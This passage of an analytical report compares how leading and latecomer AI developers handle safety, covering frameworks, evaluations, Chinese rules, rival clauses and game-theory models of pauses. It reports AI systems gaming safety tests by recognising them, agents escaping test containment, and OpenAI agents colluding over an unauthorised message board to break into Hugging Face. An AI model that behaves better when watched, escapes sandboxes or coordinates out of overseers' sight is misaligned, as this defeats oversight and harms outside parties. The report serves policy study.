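Some of this improvement may be misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in normal use. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published results for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It used Anthropic's test, in which a fictional situation threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to doing so nearly as often as American ones (Chow 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent (Constantin 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 per cent.

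Neo Research attributed the increase to the models' greater general ability, so the increase does not show that anyone trained them to cheat. Fangcun and Concordia AI both saw signs that DeepSeek's models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. The shutdown figures could therefore be too low, and part of the gain over earlier versions could come from the models getting better at recognising tests. Tests that simply ask a dangerous question are probably less affected, because a model that refuses the question in a test is likely to refuse a real user who asks it in the same words.

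The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Claude's score suggests the warning applies at least as much to the leaders' models.

### When developers adopted safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies pledged to produce frameworks by February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu signed, but DeepSeek did not.

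| Developer | First public chatbot or open-weight model | First framework | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 |
| OpenAI | November 2022 | December 2023 | 13 |
| Google | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 |
| xAI | November 2023 | February 2025 (draft) | 15 |
| Meta | February 2023 | February 2025 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | November 2023 | None by end of 2025 | Over 25 |
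| Mistral | September 2023 | None by end of 2025 | Over 27 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | March 2023 | None by end of 2025 | Over 33 |

The evaluation organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025. None was Chinese, and Mistral was not among them, so Zhipu, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French, had both missed the deadline they had agreed to. This is some evidence that being a latecomer matters in itself, or at least that Chinese law is not the only explanation.

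xAI looks better if one counts from each company's founding. OpenAI took eight years to publish a framework and Anthropic more than two and a half, while xAI published a draft in just under two. This roughly fits the optimistic guess, since xAI could read three finished examples before writing its own. But the pledge seems to have affected the timing more than anything Meta and xAI had learned, since Meta published its framework a week before the summit that served as the deadline, and xAI published its draft on the opening day.

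xAI's draft covered only future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. The revision took six. In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report.

### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's first framework covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own. It defined four levels of risk and barred OpenAI from releasing a model that remained above the second level after safeguards. Google's first framework covered autonomy, biology, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic tied each level of capability to a set of protections and said it would pause if it could not put them in place in time. The leaders have since changed these rules, partly to account for rivals that are less careful.

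Meta's framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons but left out loss of human control. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it listed. The word "uniquely" makes the rule easier for a latecomer to satisfy. If a leader's model can already give the same help, the latecomer's model does not uniquely enable the catastrophe, even though the leader may block dangerous requests and the latecomer may publish its weights.

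The final version of xAI's framework did cover loss of control and was unusually specific. It required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests and to keep its rate of lying below half in a test of honesty under pressure. These limits are easier to check than a promise to manage risk responsibly, but a model could lie 49 per cent of the time and still pass. It is evidently much easier to copy the form of a leader's framework than to decide where the limits should be.

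A published safety framework is weaker evidence of a company's own choices than it used to be. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish one, so an American company that does so may only be obeying the law.

### Comparing latecomers across countries

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Two American companies, xAI and Meta, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, each received a D. Alibaba received a D−.

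American latecomers' grades are closer to those of Chinese latecomers than to those of American leaders. The graders rely heavily on published documents and on practices that the leaders helped to establish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The institute also graded companies' plans to prevent AI from escaping human control, and gave every company a D or lower.

Stanford University's December 2025 transparency index covers much more than safety. For example, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* examines what DeepSeek disclosed about V3's training data. xAI tied for the lowest score in the index, 14 out of 100, below DeepSeek and Alibaba, so Chinese companies are not always the most secretive.

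Developers' responses to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have been more mixed. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release and report serious incidents to the European Commission. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law, and no major Chinese developer had signed.

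Mistral probably signed the code largely because the EU is its home market and the code is an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act. By signing, Mistral also committed to writing the framework it had failed to produce after the 2024 pledge, although the code does not generally require companies to publish their frameworks in full. Meta had the money and staff to comply, so the cost of safety or a lack of absorptive capacity is unlikely to explain its refusal to sign.

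### Chinese rules and commitments

China has regulated chatbots more directly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires companies to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their models should refuse and to test each model on a random sample of at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample.

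The standard mostly covers illegal content, political speech, discrimination and privacy. Chinese developers have responded to the political part. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. A government can evidently get latecomers to add controls that customers abroad do not want, if it checks for them before launch. Until recently, Chinese regulators paid much less attention to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

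In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, set up safety teams and be more open about risks. Unlike the companies that signed the international pledge, they did not have to name a level of risk at which they would stop. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers these commitments and reports that Chinese plans for technical standards had begun to include frontier risks.

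China created a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes in February 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as a sign that catastrophic risk had entered official discussion. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a state safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. The stated concerns include data leaks and models that make things up, both of which harm customers directly. The third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September, explicitly covers loss of control, which earlier versions also mentioned. The framework is a policy document, and officials are still only planning a law covering AI's whole life cycle.

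An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, went further in November, warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The article did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Analysts in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought stricter rules might come as Chinese models approached the frontier.

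### The change in autumn 2026

Several Chinese companies became more careful, or at least more open about being careful, after SemiAnalysis's count ended in September. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists the main examples:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese developer.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
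- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

Moonshot's and Alibaba's decisions are the more informative ones because a developer that weakens its product or withholds the weights gives up some of what attracts customers, while one that publishes a long report loses little. But Alibaba may have kept its best model closed simply to charge for it, so its decision is not clear evidence of caution.

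A few months is too short to show a lasting change, and five companies' best-known models could improve while dozens of smaller models are still released without any report. But a claim about Chinese developers that relies only on the SemiAnalysis count is already somewhat out of date.

### Failures at the leading companies

The most serious known incident of 2026 happened at a leading developer, OpenAI. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them.

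OpenAI had a safety framework, experienced staff and years of practice at such tests. The failure occurred during safety testing and harmed an outsider. A latecomer with weaker agents might have run the same badly isolated test without causing damage.

Containment problems extend beyond OpenAI. In August the American security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for testing hacking, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The newspaper also mentions similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Leaders and latecomers seem to share this problem, perhaps because nobody yet has a reliable way to contain very capable agents. Latecomers in electric cars similarly had no proven protection against battery fires to copy.

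The number of publicly known incidents is a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that investigates its failures and lets outsiders publish the details will look worse than one that says nothing. But disclosure does not excuse the failures, and some of the leaders' own staff are unhappy. Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". This is one person's judgement, though an unusually well-informed one.

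Leaders' mistakes can matter more because their models are more capable. But a latecomer that releases its model's weights cannot recall them, so even if it is less dangerous than the leader today, it could be doing more lasting damage with a model of the same ability.

### What could explain the difference

Latecomers have generally published less, written frameworks later and released models with weaker safeguards, but being behind may not be the reason. All three leaders are American and offer their best models only through their own services or approved partners, while many latecomers publish their weights and some have far less money. Any of these differences could also explain the pattern.

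A lack of knowledge does not convincingly explain the behavior of the Chinese companies as a group. Import AI describes a study in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for much the same dangers Western researchers worry about, with similar results. Inferential Gap finds that American laboratories have heavily influenced the safety views of Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder. The ideas had reached Zhipu's leadership even though the company was slow to publish a framework or test results. Its engineers may still have lacked practical experience.

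There is some direct evidence of racing as a motive. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips, explained in a September 2026 post why he kept working on systems that might soon do his job better than he could. He wrote that other companies would develop them anyway if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). However, Liu was writing about his career and did not say that DeepSeek skipped safety tests to save time. An engineer at a leading company could also give the same reason for staying.

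xAI and OpenAI are both American, so national law cannot explain why xAI's safety record is worse on most of these measures. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and around the start of 2026 it produced sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. These failures had obvious victims, and xAI could have prevented many of them with ordinary filters. But xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so the failures may reflect his preferences more than the company's position as a latecomer.

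Following one company over time helps hold its founder and culture constant. Google published its framework in May 2024, when most people thought it was behind OpenAI. In 2025 it was late with the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which topped a popular ranking on release. Google was thus more punctual when it was behind, which is the opposite of the pessimistic guess, but two events are very little evidence.

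DeepSeek's history suggests that something other than its place in the race changed its approach to safety. It was still behind the frontier in autumn 2026, yet its newer models were safer than those it had released in the spring, and it had paid for an outside evaluation. Its position behind the leaders had stayed the same, so it cannot explain the change. Possible causes include pressure from regulators, bad publicity, cheaper safety methods and alarm at what its own models could do.

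## How leaders and governments respond when the gap closes

A latecomer can make AI more dangerous without releasing anything unsafe itself. If DeepSeek's progress led OpenAI to test its next model for a week instead of a month, the added risk would come from OpenAI's model. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts this kind of reaction, but leaders and governments can instead try to hold the follower back, slow down alongside it or help it become safer.

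### What the leaders' rules say about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic and Google have made similar allowances.

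| Framework | If rivals have weaker safeguards | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its own, because its model would add little risk | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google, February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements | To confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
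| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause on its own | To publish regular risk reports, and to delay if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still starts by identifying capabilities that could cause severe harm without extra protection.

The argument for these clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. Anthropic made this argument in 2026, adding that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

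The case against them is that they can lower standards for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between measuring risk against a fixed historical standard and measuring only what a new model adds to the existing risk. Suppose each developer may add 0.2 percentage points to the existing chance of a catastrophe. Five releases could then raise it by one percentage point without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit of 0.2 points in total would stop the second release.

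OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps only if the rival has some protection, because even a weak filter is more protective than none. An open-weight release also makes the exception hard to end, because nobody can recall the model. A leader may misjudge a rival that tests its models but publishes nothing.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its clause publicly. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its own models broke into Hugging Face and tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework for these practices.

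### Cases in which a rival shortened testing

Few cases of competition shortening safety tests are well documented, though people often assert that it happens. One of the best documented is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had nine days for their tests, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results. According to its sources, executives wanted to launch before Google's event. The evidence comes from accounts by people familiar with the work, and OpenAI has denied cutting corners.

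Google had responded to ChatGPT in a similar way. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal plan for a "green lane" that would speed up ethical reviews of AI products. Under the plan, Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. The article is good evidence that Google intended to shorten reviews, but it does not show which tests, if any, Google dropped.

Neither case involved a rival that was far behind. The best-known reaction to a latecomer came in January 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to DeepSeek's R1 by promising to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini a few days later, but it had already planned to release the model around the end of January, and it published a safety report the same day. The episode shows that a latecomer can influence a leader's plans, or at least its publicity, but it doesn't show that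 OpenAI shortened any tests.

Sources told the Financial Times in 2025 that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, and they also blamed competition. Their account suggests a general trend but does not link a particular cut in testing time to a particular rival's release. Companies rarely publish their testing schedules, so there may be other cases outsiders cannot see.

Leaders can also slow down when followers are close. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. That August, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing a run needs, so without spare chips a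 ten-week run would take 12 weeks.

According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded in September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. For at least a few weeks, the break-in and the test results seem to have mattered more to the company than competition from trailing rivals.

### Speeding up

The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan treats winning the AI race as essential to national security and the economy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. One safety argument for speed is that a careful leader with a long lead has time to stop later, when the danger is greatest.

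Gan's work on catch-up time gives this argument some support, but a faster leader also gives the follower more to copy. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion. If the leader doubles its speed and the follower's own research stays the same, the equations imply that the lead eventually settles at only 6.8 months, with the follower also moving twice as fast as before. The leader could then stop for about 17 months, rather than 12, before the follower caught up, but both would have had much less time to learn about safety.

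The extra room is useful only if the leader stops, which may be hard for a company that has sped up to attract customers and investors.

### Restricting chips and distillation

A government can instead try to slow the follower. The Action Plan relies on export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening, as Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) explains. AI companies can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts or hiding their models' reasoning.

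Gan compares three such restrictions in a scenario where the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing. The first two represent limits on chips, and the third represents better protection of the leader's methods.

| Restriction on the follower | Longest pause before it overtakes | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Chance with the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
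| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research is 25 per cent slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 15.2 months | 25% | 18% |

The absolute risks are illustrative, but in every case more than half of the benefit comes from using the extra time for a longer pause. The calculation doesn't account for the cost of the restrictions or whether a government could enforce them.

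Restrictions can also unintentionally reduce safety. American sanctions delayed some of the British security testing of Huawei's equipment and led the company to replace components that inspectors already understood. An AI latecomer cut off from foreign technology might similarly have to use new methods whose hazards nobody has recorded. Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking that reasoning for signs of deception.

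A restriction's effect on the follower's willingness to take risks is harder to predict. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a weak follower avoids risks, while a hostile one that is still fairly close to the leader takes them. A restriction that widens the gap a little but makes the follower much more hostile could therefore lead it to take more risks.

### Calls to slow down together

In Gan's model of three competing companies, a company that slows down alone achieves little. If one almost stops its capability research, the other two still devote 35 per cent of their computing to it, down from 50 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, but it would fall to 6 per cent if all three followed the same rule.

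A leader that slows down alone can increase the total risk when a foreign follower keeps racing. Gan considers a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The leader slows most near the end, when its systems are most powerful, so the follower has time to build equally dangerous ones. This result assumes the danger ends once the first country finishes.

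OpenAI made a similar argument for shared rules in autumn 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in AI safety. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards.

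The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass.

Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give it one in eight, for a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and produces a single number, but a developer can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

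*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI has published how its own scores changed over time and has proposed using perplexity alongside other tests.

One commentator judged that Kimi K3 is further behind in pre-training than in later stages of training. If so, perplexity would make it look weaker than it is, and a limit based mainly on perplexity could restrain the leaders first and leave a latecomer free to catch up in other ways.

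### The White House accord

Gan discusses the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep the models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent board members should oversee the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

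All of this is voluntary. The accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In the model, raising the share of computing that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The companies offset part of the benefit by racing faster. With the same share devoted to safety and a common limit on research, the chance would be 4 per cent.

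The model cannot show whether the audits would work. Audits could matter most for xAI and Meta, whose published safety practices have been weaker than those of the three leaders. Mistral and the Chinese developers have not signed.

### How long a pause between rivals could last

The most ambitious way to slow down together is an agreement between countries. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause.

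Gan uses a simple game to work out how long such a pause could hold. Each country values the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m per month and have w months, their chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from the pause and the race. That limits m to 0.056, so inspectors need at least about 6.9 months (0.383/0.056).

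The time a cheating follower would need to catch the paused leader shrinks even if both countries have obeyed the agreement until then, because they keep adding chips. A follower would need 12 months if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 if it started after two. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, when the countries would no longer be willing to pay for enough monitoring.

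| Terms of the agreement | Catch-up time needed | Last month the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Leader needs a month to restart | 7.9 months | 14.8 |
| Verified matched safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.8 months | Never |

Under matched safety research, the follower does as much safety research as the leader and lets inspectors confirm it. In Gan's example, this cuts the assumed chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. That raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to about 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring.

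The extra 6.6 months illustrate how a safety measure could help hold an agreement together, but they are not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence of what governments value. With the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. A closer rival also leaves less time for an agreement, and if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, the basic agreement could not begin.

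### Helping a rival with safety

A leader can also share its safety methods. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when countries do this for nuclear weapons. He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A country can explain a simple protection in general terms, but sharing a complex one may require close contact between weapons scientists, who could reveal secrets.

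Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In December 1962 a senior Pentagon official described the principle in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. The general description revealed little about American warheads. By the 1990s the locks were much more closely integrated with the weapons, and when China asked for help with them, the American government refused because it feared revealing too much about warhead design.

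Other kinds of help revealed less. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States supplied Russia with secure containers and better protection for the railway wagons that carried warheads. From 2001 it gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision equipment and training to guard its nuclear sites, but not the locks. Some Pakistani officials reportedly worried that American devices might contain hidden switches to disable their weapons. A rival may therefore refuse a safety measure even when the leader is willing to share it.

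Some AI safety methods are easy to share in the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and a leader can describe an accident without explaining how it trained the model. Tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons are more sensitive, because the questions and answers could themselves help someone build one. A safety method can also make a model more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

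Gan's simulations suggest that sharing works much better if the leader also slows down. These figures assume that the danger continues until both countries have finished:

| Leader's policy | Follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate | Follower learns at the leader's rate | Follower learns at half the rate and adopts half of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
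| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |

In a full-speed race, better safety learning lowers the chance of catastrophe by only five percentage points. With a pause, adopting half of the leader's safety progress lowers that chance from 94 to 47 per cent, probably because the leader has more safety knowledge to share before its systems become most dangerous.

Extending Gan's agreement to matched research would require more than publishing methods, because inspectors would have to confirm that the follower was using its computing power for safety. They might need to see how it trains its models, and a government could find that as revealing as the help China asked for in the 1990s.
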